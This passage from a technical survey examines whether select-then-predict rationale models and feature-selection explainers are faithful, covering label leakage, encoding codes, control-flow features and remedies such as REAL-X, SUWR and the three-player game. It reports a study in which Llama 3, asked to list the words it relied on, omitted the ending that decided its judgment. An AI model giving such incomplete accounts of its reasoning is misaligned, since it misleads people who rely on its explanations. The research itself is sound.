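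The set of all inputs that the model maps into B would always get a perfect score, because it is both sufficient and necessary for B. But in a neural network, the boundary of this set is usually too complicated to interpret. A high score therefore shows that a simple shape comes close to the model's boundary. The score describes the model's behaviour over many inputs and doesn't identify the evidence in any one of them.

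### What replaces the missing parts

All of these results depend on what replaces the removed inputs. If they become 0 instead of coin flips, the baseline of AND is 0, and so is the average after removing either input. The necessity gap falls from 0.25 to 0, and each input counts as fully necessary, as it does in logic. Kelly and Chockler set removed pixels to 0, Bharti and colleagues used the average image to find their masks, and Chen and colleagues used values from other cases. The sizes of their sets therefore aren't directly comparable.

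The filling can also change which features look most important. Suppose a model outputs x₁ + 3x₂ and the input is (5, 1). Replacing a feature with 0 lowers the output by 5 for x₁ and by 3 for x₂. If the average values are 4 and 0, replacing a feature with its average lowers the output by 1 for x₁ and by 3 for x₂, so x₂ now looks more important. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove that the best attribution method for a linear model depends on whether removing a feature means setting it to zero or adding noise. They also ranked more than 15 methods on a large image classifier by deleting the highest-scoring pixels, and the ranking changed with the filling. Most of the fillings they examined were not neutral either, because the network confidently predicted some class even when nothing of the original image remained, much as the CT network gave the average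 scan a score of 0.64.

When features are correlated, the question we answer depends on how we fill in a removed input. Suppose a model outputs input 1 and ignores input 2, but in the data input 2 is always a copy of input 1. Both inputs are 1, and the baseline is 0.5. If we remove one input, we can fill it in independently of the input we kept, or conditionally, with a value that fits the input we kept.

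| Selected input | Filling | Sufficiency gap | Necessity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, which the model reads | independent | 0 | 0 |
| Input 2, which it ignores | independent | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Input 1, which the model reads | conditional | 0 | 0.5 |
| Input 2, which it ignores | conditional | 0 | 0.5 |

Independent filling identifies which input the model uses, but it tests combinations that never occur in the data. Conditional filling avoids these combinations but cannot distinguish the two inputs. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) describes this as a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data, and makes the choice depend on the explanation's purpose. Bharti and colleagues prove that, if the model outputs the true expected label, then under conditional filling f_S(x) is the expected label given only the selected parts. The two gaps then measure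 what the parts of an input reveal about its label, regardless of which parts the model uses.

The redrawn faces are an example of conditional filling. The diffusion model gave them smiling mouths because smiling eyes and dimples usually appear with smiling mouths. A network that used only the mouth would have passed the same test, so the result shows that the rest of a face predicts a smile, but not that the network uses those other features.

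## Does hiding the rest of the input guarantee that the rationale explains the decision?

The claim that select-then-predict systems are faithful by construction is true of the predictor but not of the whole system, because the selector's choice can depend on words it leaves out of the rationale.

### The predictor and the whole system

Let m(x) be the mask that the selector chooses for the text x, and let g be the predictor. The system as a whole computes

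f(x) = g(m(x) ⊙ x).

If we hold the mask m(x) fixed, changing a dropped word can't change the output of g, but when the system runs normally, that change can alter the mask and therefore the output.

Suppose the selector keeps "The acting is superb" from the film review, and the predictor outputs "positive". The sentence was necessary for the predictor, which had no other evidence. But if we delete it from the review and run the whole system again, the selector keeps "I loved every minute" instead and the predictor still outputs "positive", so the deleted sentence was not necessary for the system as a whole.

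The rationale may not be sufficient for the system either. If the acting sentence stays in place but "I loved every minute" becomes "I hated every minute", the selector may keep the changed sentence. The predictor then outputs "negative", even though the review still contains every word of the original rationale.

To understand the decision, we would therefore have to understand the selector, which is usually a neural network as opaque as the predictor. In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) tested how predictable selectors are. They trained two systems on short sentences from film reviews, replaced one word at a time with a near-synonym, and kept only the cases where the predicted label stayed the same. The selection changed in 33.5% of these cases for the system with a continuous mask and 22.6% for the one with a yes-or-no mask. In the continuous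 system, about 70% of the changes affected words other than the one replaced. Graduate students who knew machine learning then tried to match selections to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 pairs right, where guessing would give about 40.

Some of this instability may be harmless, since a sentence that contains two good reasons for the decision allows two good rationales. Still, the students couldn't work out why the selector had chosen one set of words over another.

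### A selection that gives away the label

A selector can also predict the label itself and encode it in its choice of words. In a toy example from *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, the selector keeps only the first word of every text in one class and only the last word of every text in the other. The predictor can then identify the class from the word's position alone. This short rationale is sufficient under the formal definition because it determines the label, even though the word may be uninformative, such as "the". Yu and colleagues call this *degeneration*, and later papers call it encoding or *label leakage*.

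Hiding the positions wouldn't prevent it. The selector could keep a full stop from every positive text and a comma from every negative one.

Yu and colleagues suspected a code of this kind when they trained the 2016 system on descriptions of how beers look. The system often selected colour words, and they suggest that it used some colours to signal a good rating and others a bad one. Its accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a model given the full text. But colour is part of a beer's appearance, so the selected words could also be weak evidence for the rating rather than a code.

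In a more telling experiment, they gave the selector the label that a separate classifier had predicted from the full review, and let it keep 10% of the words. Accuracy rose from 82.1% to 87.1%, close to the 87.6% of a model that read the whole review, but the share of selected words that fell within the human annotations dropped from 86.1% to 68.4%. We would expect better predictions and less relevant words if the selection itself encoded the label.

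Selected words that encode the verdict can also look like an ordinary rationale. Zheng and colleagues describe a system in which a hidden classifier first classifies the whole text as positive or negative. The selector then keeps the three most positive words for a positive verdict, or the three most negative for a negative one. Readers would find these rationales sensible, but the verdict came from the hidden classifier. A single network could learn to imitate both the classifier and the selector, and the result would look like any other select-then-predict system.

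In 2021, Jacovi and Goldberg proposed making the prediction before selecting the rationale, an approach summarized in *This Reads Like That* (2023). The model predicts from the full text, and a selector then adds words to a rationale until the rationale alone gives the same prediction. This approach gives up the guarantee that the predictor saw only the rationale, but it is explicit that the decision came from the full text.

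### One pixel for ten digits

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that the usual training objective can reward codes. They studied L2X and INVASE, two methods that train a selector and a predictor together. L2X keeps a fixed number of parts. INVASE makes a separate choice for each part, with a penalty λ for each one it keeps, and maximizes

E[log q(y | m ⊙ x) − λ Σ mᵢ].

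Their lemma concerns an input with D parts and K possible labels, where the input always determines the label. If K is no larger than D, and the penalty grows with the number of parts kept, the best selector and predictor never keep more than one part. The proof assigns each label its own position. The selector computes the label and keeps only the part at that position, and the predictor infers the label from the position. Since this system makes no errors, keeping more parts would only increase the penalty.

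The proof assumes that the predictor can recognize a blank and that both networks are flexible enough to learn the code. Training may also fail to find the best solution. The lemma allows the kept part to be meaningful, but the objective doesn't favor meaningful text. With evenly split film reviews, the best score comes from keeping nothing for one verdict and any single sentence for the other, even one about the running time. A selector that keeps one sentence of the reviewer's opinion from every review incurs twice the penalty on average.

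A related lemma covers inputs that leave the label uncertain, where each mask can encode a different set of label probabilities. If at most two of ten sentences are kept, there are 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 possible masks, enough to encode the probability of "positive" in steps of less than two percentage points.

Jethani and colleagues then trained the methods on images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. For every method, they chose the setting that kept the fewest pixels while staying within 5% of the 97.8% accuracy of a model given the full image. L2X met this condition with one pixel per image. The predictor used the pixel's location to identify which digit the selector had recognized.

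To expose such codes, they built an evaluator called EVAL-X. It learns to predict the label from random selections, in which each part has a 50% chance of being kept whatever the input. It maximizes

E[log q(y | r ⊙ x)],

where r is the random mask. Because r is independent of the input, its pattern carries no information about the label, so there is no code to learn. A new model trained on the selector's own masks could learn the code and give the selection a high score, as *Don't be fooled* (2023) points out.

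| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

REAL-X is the paper's own method, described below. BASE-X uses the same optimization technique but trains its two networks together. For some images of 1s and 7s, BASE-X selected only a few pixels or none.

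The 11.4% for L2X is close to guessing, partly because of how the evaluator was trained. A random mask keeps about 392 of the 784 pixels, so EVAL-X's training would practically never have included an image with just one. But even a perfect evaluator could not distinguish ten digits with 96% accuracy from the brightness of one pixel.

### How much can leak past a sparse prior?

The lemma doesn't apply directly to Paranjape and colleagues' objective, because their KL penalty is lowest when each sentence has selection probability π, not when the selector keeps nothing. The penalty also limits how much information a mask can carry about the label, since its average is at least I(X; M), the information the mask carries about the text.

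A selector can stay within that limit and still encode the verdict in its choice of sentences. As a worked example, suppose half the reviews are positive and half negative, each review has ten sentences, and π = 0.2. A selector that can classify every review correctly keeps the opening sentence, whatever its content, with probability 0.9 if the review is positive and 0.05 if it is negative. It keeps every other sentence with probability 0.2, which adds no penalty because it matches π.

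The KL formula gives a penalty of 1.146 nats for a positive review and 0.094 for a negative one, or 0.62 on average. A predictor that ignores the words and answers "positive" whenever the opening sentence is present, and "negative" otherwise, is right for 90% of positive reviews and 95% of negative ones, for an overall accuracy of 92.5%.

The code would work even better at test time, when the model keeps the two highest-ranked sentences. The opening sentence would rank first in every positive review and last in every negative one, so whether the model kept it would always reveal the verdict.

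Whether training would favour this code depends on β, the weight on the penalty. The code lowers the best possible cross-entropy by 0.43 nats, from 0.693 to 0.263. At β = 1, the value Paranjape and colleagues used, it increases the penalty by more than that. No code that uses the mask alone can reduce the total loss at β = 1, because every nat of information about the label adds at least one nat to the penalty.

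A smaller β removes this protection. In the earlier calculation, β had to be about 0.19 for an ideal selector to keep a decisive sentence with probability 0.9. At that value, the code incurs a penalty of only 0.12 nats and still saves 0.43.

The penalty also doesn't depend on whether a selector's preference encodes the verdict or stays constant. One selector might always favour the opening sentence over the closing one, while another might favour the opening sentence in positive reviews and the closing one in negative reviews. If both select the favoured sentence with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.05, they incur the same penalty on every text, but only the second selector's preference reveals the verdict.

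### Leaving out the part that decides what matters

Leakage can also occur when every selected part is relevant. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. A troponin blood test indicates heart damage. If the result is abnormal, a heart scan is informative, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can use the troponin result to choose which image to keep, and keep only that image. The predictor can then infer the troponin result from which image it receives, so the rationale doesn't need to include the result.

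They call troponin a *control flow* feature because it affects the outcome only by determining which other features matter. Their second lemma assumes that each branch of the decision uses a different set of features. Under that assumption, and with a penalty that grows with the rationale's length, the best selector leaves out the features that choose between branches.

They tested this on artificial data with 11 inputs, where the sign of the last input determines which of the others affect the label. The last input therefore matters in every case, but L2X selected it in only 24% to 62% of cases, depending on the dataset, and INVASE in 38% to 47%.

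Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, found the same kind of omission in text. They wrote short reviews that describe the writer's day with one adjective and a film with another. Each review ends with either "that is it" or an instruction to reverse the adjectives. They asked Meta's language model Llama 3 to judge the sentiment about the film and list all the words it had relied on.

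The ending of one review determined whether "hollow" or "resplendent" described the film, with the other adjective describing the day. Llama 3 selected only "hollow" when it described the film, and only "resplendent" when a different ending reversed the adjectives. Only the ending had changed, so it must have affected the selection, yet the model did not select it. In more than 70% of cases, the model selected the adjective that described the film but not the ending that determined which one did.

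Llama 3 read the whole review when it judged the sentiment, so this wasn't a select-then-predict system. The reviews were also artificial, so we can't infer from the 70% how often models omit such words from ordinary explanations. But a reader who saw only "hollow" would wrongly conclude that the ending was irrelevant.

### Training the predictor on random selections

REAL-X, the remedy that Jethani and colleagues propose, trains its predictor on random masks, as EVAL-X does, so the predictor never adjusts to the selector's choices. The selector then learns to choose a small set of parts from which this predictor can predict well. It gains nothing by using a code, because the predictor has had no chance to learn it.

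A perfect predictor of this kind, averaged over its random masks, would give p(y | x_S), the label probabilities given only the selected values. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) argue for the same standard because averaging over the removed features, given the ones that remain, is in their view the only removal method consistent with the rules of probability.

On the artificial data, REAL-X always selected the control flow feature, but it also selected more irrelevant features. In one dataset, 10.7% of its selections were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE. Two radiologists ranked the methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays by how well they supported a diagnosis of an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29. These rankings are evidence that REAL-X's selections are plausible, but they don't show that the selections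 are faithful.

Random masks don't stop the selector from using hidden information to choose what it shows. Puli and colleagues demonstrate this with three fair coin flips, a, b and c. The label has a 90% chance of matching a if c is 1, and a 90% chance of matching b if c is 0. Suppose the selector may show only one flip, and shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0.

A predictor trained on random masks learns to predict whatever value it sees, because a and b each match the label 70% of the time. Each one matters in half of the cases and is right by chance in half of the rest. The selector always shows the flip that matters, which raises the predictor's accuracy to 90%. The extra 20 points come from c, which the rationale never includes.

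Puli and colleagues found that REAL-X learned this strategy when it could keep only one part. On similar artificial data, its selections matched the strategy for at least 80% of inputs. They also built an image task in which a colour determines which of two animal pictures sets the label. REAL-X always selected the picture that set the label and never the colour.

In text, a selector could exploit such a predictor by choosing misleading evidence for a correct verdict. Another of their examples is a review that describes a terrible day and a film that was "not great". The selector could use "not great" to identify the verdict as negative, then show the predictor only "terrible", which is a stronger sign of a negative review when seen alone. The prediction would be right even though the rationale came from the description of the writer's day.

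### What may a selector look at?

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, turned these observations into definitions. Let S be the set of selected parts and x_S their values. A selector has no label leakage if, for every possible selection,

p(y | x_S) = p(y | x_S, M = S).

M = S means that the selector chose exactly those parts. Knowing that it chose them must add no information about the label beyond what their values give. In the coin example, the probability that the label matches a is 0.7 on the left and 0.9 on the right, so the selector leaks. Puli and colleagues independently defined encoding by the same condition.

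Oosterhuis and colleagues also define *feature leakage*, where the choice of which parts to show reveals the values of the hidden parts. They illustrate both kinds of leakage with an example in which the label is the sum of two coin flips.

| Flips | What the selector shows | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | first flip, 1 | 2 |
| 0 and 1 | second flip, 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | second flip, 0 | 1 |
| 0 and 0 | nothing | 0 |

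The selector shows only 0.75 flips on average, yet what it shows is always enough to identify both flips and therefore the label. Someone who didn't know how the selector chooses which flips to show, and saw only that the second flip was 1, could not tell whether the sum was 1 or 2.

They prove that a selector has neither kind of leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values in that selection. The usual design, in which the selector reads the whole input and shows a small part of it, does not guarantee this.

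Their own method, SUWR, meets this condition by revealing the input in steps. It chooses what to reveal first without seeing any of the input, then uses the revealed values to decide whether to stop or reveal more. Because it never hides a value it has revealed, the final rationale contains everything that influenced the selection.

If the parts can take any combination of values and the selector must keep exactly one, it can meet this definition only by choosing blindly. A selector that reads a review in order and keeps the first opinion it finds would fail, because choosing the fourth sentence reveals that the first three contained no opinion. This leak seems much less serious than choosing a full stop to signal "positive", but the definition treats any leakage as a failure, so it doesn't measure how misleading a rationale is.

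To test existing methods, Oosterhuis and colleagues calculated the best accuracy that a selector without leakage could achieve at each rationale length on a small artificial problem. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet all exceeded this limit, so all four must have leaked. TabNet predicted perfectly from two of ten inputs, although the label depended on all ten. SUWR stayed within the limit. In this test, the methods trained on every possible input, which makes codes easier to learn than training on a sample does.

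Avoiding leakage needn't reduce accuracy on new data. On one artificial dataset with a control flow feature, SUWR scored 0.810, INVASE 0.792 and REAL-X 0.748, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Oosterhuis and colleagues suggest that the other methods overfit because of codes they learn in training. They also found SUWR more accurate than REAL-X on images of digits and clothing. These tests did not include text, and revealing a long document step by step could take many rounds.

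### Filling the gaps with random values

A code based on positions works only if the predictor can tell which parts are missing. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) therefore fills the gaps with values drawn at random from the data, instead of a fixed blank that would mark them. Its selector gives each part a weight between 0 and 1 and mixes the part's true value with a random one in that proportion. This lets the selector and predictor train together by ordinary gradient descent.

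Ellinson and colleagues also extend the earlier theory to what they call *switch features*, which matter only through the range they fall in. If ice cream sales depend on whether the temperature is above 25 degrees, a selector can hide the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor can learn that a blank means "warm". The label stays predictable and the rationale gets shorter. They prove that a selector can omit a switch feature at least as often as its most common range occurs. For a feature equally likely to be positive or negative, that is half the time. In their experiments, INVASE identified such a feature in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%, while Hide&Seek and REAL-X typically identified it every time.

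One objection to REAL-X is that its separately trained predictor must handle every possible selection, and the number of selections doubles with each added input. On three artificial datasets with a switch feature, Hide&Seek found 97% to 99% of the relevant inputs and REAL-X found 88% to 98%. A typical run took 5 seconds for Hide&Seek and 76 for REAL-X. REAL-X's lower scores may partly reflect tuning, since Oosterhuis and colleagues report 97% to 100% for it on a similar benchmark, though with many more irrelevant inputs.

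Ellinson and colleagues credit REAL-X with avoiding leakage, while the 2024 papers conclude that it leaks. These results are compatible because REAL-X prevents the predictor from learning what a blank means, but its selector can still use hidden information to choose what to show. The selector did this when it could keep only one part of the input, though it selects the switch feature when it can keep enough parts.

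Hide&Seek has a similar weakness. Ellinson and colleagues say that leakage is impossible in an ideal version that keeps or replaces each part of the input and draws the replacements from their true distribution given the kept parts. They treat the selection as fixed in this argument, but a selector chooses it after reading the input. They acknowledge this problem in their appendix for an alternative way of generating replacements.

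A selector can reveal the label through its choice of what to keep, even when what it keeps is irrelevant. Suppose an input contains ten fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, that are unrelated to the label, which is also 0 or 1. The selector works out the label from the rest of the input, which it then hides. It keeps every flip that equals the label and replaces the others with fresh random flips. Each flip that the predictor receives now has a 75% chance of equalling the label. If the predictor takes a majority vote and guesses when there is a tie, it gets the label right about 95% of the time.

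This code keeps five flips on average, so with a length penalty it would score worse than a single decisive input, if one existed. When the evidence is spread over many inputs, the code could incur a smaller penalty than selecting that evidence.

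## Can a selector be trained to leave no evidence outside the rationale?

When a selector is trained only for accuracy and brevity, including a second sufficient sentence does little to improve its training objective. Researchers have tried to change this by adding another predictor that receives only the complement, and rewarding the selector when that predictor does badly. In the main experiments, this made the complement less informative, but a predictor could still recover the label from it far more often than chance.

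### A second predictor for the complement

*Extractive Adversarial Networks* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2018) used this idea to find personal attacks in comments on Wikipedia edits. A comment may contain several insults, each enough to classify it as an attack. If a moderator shows the writer only one of them, the writer may conclude that the rest of the comment was acceptable.

They started from the 2016 select-then-predict design and added an adversary, a network that learns to predict the label from the complement. The selector's loss gains the term

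[a((1 − m) ⊙ x) − a(0)]²,

where a is the adversary's output and a(0) is its output when every word is blank. The term is zero when the complement changes the adversary's prediction no more than an empty text would. It resembles the necessity gap of Bharti and colleagues, with an empty text as the baseline.

A good selector removes insults from attacking comments and almost nothing from harmless ones, so the adversary could recognize an attack by the blanks alone. To prevent this, Carton and colleagues sort each training batch by how strongly people rated the comments as attacks. For about half of the comments, they swap in the mask of the comment at the opposite end of the sorted order. Harmless comments then have blanks too, so the adversary has to rely on the remaining words.

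Students had highlighted the attacks in 540 test comments. The selector found 58% of the highlighted words with the adversary and 49% without it. Precision stayed at 48% and classification accuracy at 95%.

The gain was modest partly because the selector already chose more than it needed. Carton and colleagues removed phrases from its rationales one at a time, and 65% of these removals improved the loss. The other 35% made it much worse, so erring toward more phrases improved the loss on average. With the adversary, the share of unnecessary phrases fell to 47%. The new loss also penalizes evidence left in the complement, so this drop doesn't show that the predictor needed more of the phrases. The paper doesn't report how accurately the adversary could still classify the complements.

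### The three-player game

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* independently proposed a similar design. Yu and colleagues wanted to stop the selector from encoding the label. In their example, the selector does this by keeping the first word for one class and the last word for the other. The players in their game are a selector, a predictor and a complement predictor.

1. The selector reads the text and draws a mask, which divides the text into a rationale z and a complement zᶜ.
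2. The predictor estimates the label from z, and the complement predictor estimates it from zᶜ. Each adjusts its parameters to reduce its own error.
3. The selector adjusts its parameters to reduce the predictor's error while keeping the complement predictor's error higher by at least a margin h. It also pays a penalty if the rationale is too long or has too many breaks.

Written as positive cross-entropies, the two prediction losses are

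L_pred = E[−log q(y | z)] and L_comp = E[−log qᶜ(y | zᶜ)].

The selector minimizes

L_pred + λ₁ max(L_pred − L_comp + h, 0) + λ₂ L_length + λ₃ L_breaks,

where λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ are weights and

L_length = max(Σ mᵢ − s, 0) and L_breaks = max(Σ |mᵢ − mᵢ₋₁| − c, 0).

These formulas correct three slips in the paper. It gives the cross-entropies the wrong sign, uses one symbol for both the complement loss and the penalty for breaks, and subtracts c from each switch separately. A single switch counts as 1, so the penalty would always be zero if c were 1 or more.

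The film review with two sentences of praise comes from a collection with evenly split verdicts. Suppose h is 0.5 nats. If the selector keeps one sentence of praise, both predictors can identify the verdict, so both losses are zero and the margin term is 0.5. If it keeps both sentences, the complement contains only the running time, so L_comp rises to log 2, or 0.693 nats, and the margin term falls to zero. The margin term therefore makes the loss lower when the selector keeps both sentences, provided the length limit allows it.

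The game also discourages codes. Yu and colleagues leave the blanks visible, so anyone who has the complement can work out the mask M. The complement therefore reveals at least as much about the label as the mask does, and a selection that meets the margin satisfies

H(Y | M) ≥ H(Y | Zᶜ) ≥ H(Y | Z) + h.

The mask alone must leave at least h of uncertainty about the label. This requirement would cause trouble in the task of Carton and colleagues, where the selector should pick more words from attacking comments than from harmless ones. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* instead trains the predictor to resist codes. It uses attacks to expose correlations that the selector has created, then trains the predictor not to learn them.

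### What the theorem guarantees

Yu and colleagues prove that any selection method that meets their conditions for sufficiency, comprehensiveness and compactness is a global optimum of the selector's loss. If the predictors are flexible enough, the loss term L_pred equals H(Y | Z), which can't be lower than H(Y | X) and reaches that value exactly when the rationale is sufficient. The other three terms can't be negative, and each is zero exactly when its condition holds. A method that meets every condition therefore minimizes every term. If such a method exists, every global optimum also meets all the conditions.

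The paper describes its approach as "theoretically guaranteed" to find such rationales, but the theorem doesn't establish that they exist. If every text has ten sentences that each determine the label, and the selector may keep two, at least eight of them remain in the complement, so H(Y | Zᶜ) is zero. The condition requires this entropy to be at least h, which is impossible for any positive margin.

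In that case, the optimum depends on the weights. With two sentences kept, the loss is λ₁h. Keeping three to nine sentences increases the length penalty without reducing the margin term, because even one sentence left out of the rationale determines the label. The margin term falls only when the selector keeps all ten, which makes the length penalty 8λ₂. If h is no more than 0.693, keeping the whole text is better than keeping two sentences whenever 8λ₂ is less than λ₁h. Otherwise, every pair of sentences has the same loss, and the adversary doesn't affect the choice.

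The theorem also concerns the best possible solution, which training may not find. In their experiments, Yu and colleagues replaced the two cross-entropies with accuracies to keep the selector's reward bounded, so they didn't train on exactly the loss in the theorem.

### How much evidence stayed outside

They tested two selectors, each with and without the adversary. The basic one reads only the text, while the label-aware one also receives the label that an ordinary classifier predicts from the full text.

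The first task was to classify a beer's appearance rating as positive or negative, using only the sentences about appearance. Rationales averaged eight words in four pieces. The second was to choose which of 19 relations, such as cause and effect, held between two marked words in a sentence. Those rationales averaged six words in three pieces. The table gives the percentage accuracy of predictions from the rationale and from the complement.

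| Selection | Beer, rationale | Beer, complement | Relations, rationale | Relations, complement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 74.3 | 83.1 | 51.8 | 64.9 |
| Basic selector | 81.4 | 74.6 | 73.5 | 36.8 |
| Basic selector with adversary | 82.9 | 73.2 | 75.0 | 30.9 |
| Label-aware selector | 87.0 | 85.8 | 75.2 | 56.6 |
| Label-aware selector with adversary | 85.3 | 73.6 | 76.2 | 29.1 |
| Whole text | 87.1 | 51.3 | 77.8 | 4.9 |

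The last row shows a predictor's accuracy with no evidence, because the rationale is the whole text and the complement is empty. This accuracy is 51.3% on the beer reviews and 4.9% on relations. On the beer reviews, the adversary cut the label-aware selector's complement accuracy from 85.8% to 73.6%, about a third of the way to the no-evidence level. On relations, the adversary cut it from 56.6% to 29.1%, just over half of the way.

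Most of the improvement on beer reviews came from fixing a problem the label-aware selector had created. Without the adversary, its complements were more informative than those left by random selection, as we would expect if it was encoding the label and leaving the real evidence behind. With the adversary, its complement accuracy was only one point below that of the basic selector trained without an adversary. Adding the adversary to the basic selector lowered complement accuracy by just 1.4 points.

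The true reductions may be even smaller. Yu and colleagues trained a separate predictor on the complements from selectors trained without an adversary. For the other selectors, they appear to have used the adversary from training, which had to learn while the selector kept changing. A new predictor trained on the finished selector's complements might find more evidence.

The word limit explains some of the evidence left outside the rationale. In one negative beer review, the full system selected "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing", but left "washed out yellow color" and "like swamp water" in the complement. A reader could guess the verdict from the complement alone.

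On the reviews that cover several aspects of a beer, the adversary also brought selections closer to the human annotations. When the label-aware selector kept 10% of the words, the share that fell within the annotations rose from 68.4% to 85.7%. When the basic selector kept 20%, it found 85.2% of the annotated words, up from 80.0%.

### Can people still guess the verdict?

Yu and colleagues also gave two evaluators complements from the appearance reviews, with asterisks replacing the selected words. The evaluators guessed each verdict and then said whether the remaining words had been enough to predict it. They had to guess first so that they wouldn't save time by declaring every text unpredictable.

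With complements from the basic selector, people guessed 63.5% of the verdicts correctly and said that 43.5% of the texts didn't contain enough evidence. With complements from the label-aware selector and its adversary, the figures were 58.0% and 54.0%. Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time, so the second system's complements gave people little evidence about the verdict.

Networks did much better on complements from the same two systems, with accuracies of 74.6% and 73.6%. The remaining words evidently contain evidence that networks can use but people mostly can't.

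That evidence may be only a correlation in the data, but the adversary uses it like any other evidence, so training pushes the selector to include it in the rationale. In one sentence from the relation task, the writer worked for a software company to pay off college loans. The correct relation is product and producer, between "software" and "company", and Yu and colleagues say that these two words are enough. Their system also selected "working" and "loans". They suggest that words like "working" may correlate with the label in this dataset without being relevant to it. Moving such a word from the complement to the rationale makes the rationale more comprehensive but a worse explanation of the relation.

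Another test used questions from an Ubuntu forum, where the task is to find earlier questions that match a new one. The score, which measures how well the system ranks the matches, was 51.6 with the full text and 39.0 with none. The basic selector kept 20% of the words, and adding the adversary raised the rationale's score from 43.6 to 48.6. The complement's score fell only slightly, from 47.8 to 46.1. Yu and colleagues attribute this partly to the large number of informative words in each question. These questions are a real case similar to the ten decisive sentences, since a fifth of the text can't include everything that helps.

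### A test on human-rights cases

*Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2021) adapted the margin term to cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Their model reads the numbered facts of a case, keeps about 30% of the paragraphs, and predicts which articles of the human-rights convention the applicant says the state has violated. Predictions from the complement had an F1 score of 58.8 without the margin term and 59.0 with it, so the term did not make the complement less informative.

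Their version of the loss may explain this. In the original game, only the complement predictor tries to reduce its own error. Chalkidis and colleagues add that error to the combined loss for the whole network. Writing L_comp for it again, the two terms that involve the complement become

max(L_pred − L_comp + h, 0) + L_comp = max(L_pred + h, L_comp).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the complement's error when that error is below L_pred + h, and minimizing the loss lowers the error when it is above that level. If every part of the network trains on this sum, as the formula implies, the terms never reward the selector for removing evidence from the complement, so the result is weak evidence against the three-player game.

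Chalkidis and colleagues raise a different objection to the margin. If three paragraphs matter and the selector takes two, its selection can still outperform the complement. They propose a *singularity* loss, which requires the selected paragraphs to support better predictions than a random selection of the target length. They draw a new random selection for each case in every pass through the training data, and give it less weight the more it overlaps with the selector's choice. Training with this loss lowered the complement's F1 score to 55.9, with a standard deviation of 2.8 over five runs. A random classifier scored 30.8, so most of the evidence remained in the complement.

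Some of the evidence outside the rationale may have been impossible to remove, because the model mixes information between paragraphs before applying the mask. An unselected paragraph can therefore contain information from the selected ones.

### Rewarding words that change the prediction

While an adversary can push correlated words into the rationale, Zhang and colleagues want to keep them out. Their causal rationalization method adds a reward based on Pearl's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency. For each selected word j that it tests, the method estimates

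PNSⱼ = max(0, q(y | z) − q(y | z without j)),

which is how much the probability of the correct label falls when the selector drops that word and keeps the rest of the rationale. The training loss is

cross-entropy + λ × length penalty − μ × average of log(PNSⱼ + 1).

Testing each word requires another prediction, so the method tests only a random sample of the selected words, with the sample size set to 5% of the text's length. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that long texts require a lot of computation.

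They add 1 inside the logarithm to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, and say that the size of this constant doesn't affect training. But adding 1 means that a useless word lowers the reward far less in training than it does in the theory. Suppose two words have scores of 0.8 and 0. Their geometric mean, which the theory uses, is zero, while two words that each score 0.4 have a geometric mean of 0.4. With the added 1, the average logarithms are 0.294 for the first pair and 0.336 for the second.

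As with the OR classifier, the reward is higher when the selector leaves a second reason in the complement, so it doesn't train the selector to make the whole rationale necessary. With μ at 0.1, as in the experiments, keeping both sentences of praise earns nothing, while keeping only "The acting is superb" earns 0.041 nats, because dropping that sentence lowers the probability of "positive" from 1 to 0.5.

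The causal reward does help exclude irrelevant words. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with the information bottleneck of Paranjape and colleagues, which has the same length penalty but no causal reward. Both methods kept 10% of each beer review. With the reward, the F1 score for agreement with human annotations rose from 30.1 to 39.0 for aroma, from 26.8 to 28.0 for appearance and from 23.6 to 26.5 for palate. Each test set had only 200 reviews.

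Another experiment added a comma or a full stop to the start of each training review, chosen to match the label 80% of the time. In the aroma data, the bottleneck selected the added mark in 97.6% of reviews, and causal rationalization selected it in 37.9%. In the palate data, the figures were 23.2% and 3.0%. Once the rationale contains good evidence, dropping the mark hardly changes the prediction, so causal rationalization gives almost no reward for keeping it.

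### Optimizing a mask against the complement

The mask optimization method of Brinner and Zarrieß does penalize evidence in the complement. Because it works on an already trained classifier, it needs neither a trained selector nor an adversary. For a class k, it minimizes

−log p(k | kept text) + log p(k | complement) + length penalty + smoothness penalty.

The first term rewards sufficiency, the second rewards comprehensiveness, and the last two encourage compactness. Each word has a weight and a width, and its weight also raises or lowers the mask values of nearby words, with less effect on words farther away. The smoothness penalty favours large widths, which makes the method select phrases instead of isolated words. Sharp boundaries are still possible if the other terms favour them.

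In the film review, keeping only one of the two sentences of praise leaves the complement term at log 1, or zero. Keeping both lowers it to log 0.5, or −0.693, so keeping both gives a better objective value if the length penalty is small enough.

This term keeps falling after the complement has become neutral. If a mostly positive review contains some criticism, a complement made up of that criticism might have only a 1% probability of being positive, and the term would then be −4.6. The objective therefore rewards separating the evidence for a class from the evidence against it, which is more than necessity requires. Carton and colleagues' loss is instead lowest when the complement supports neither label.

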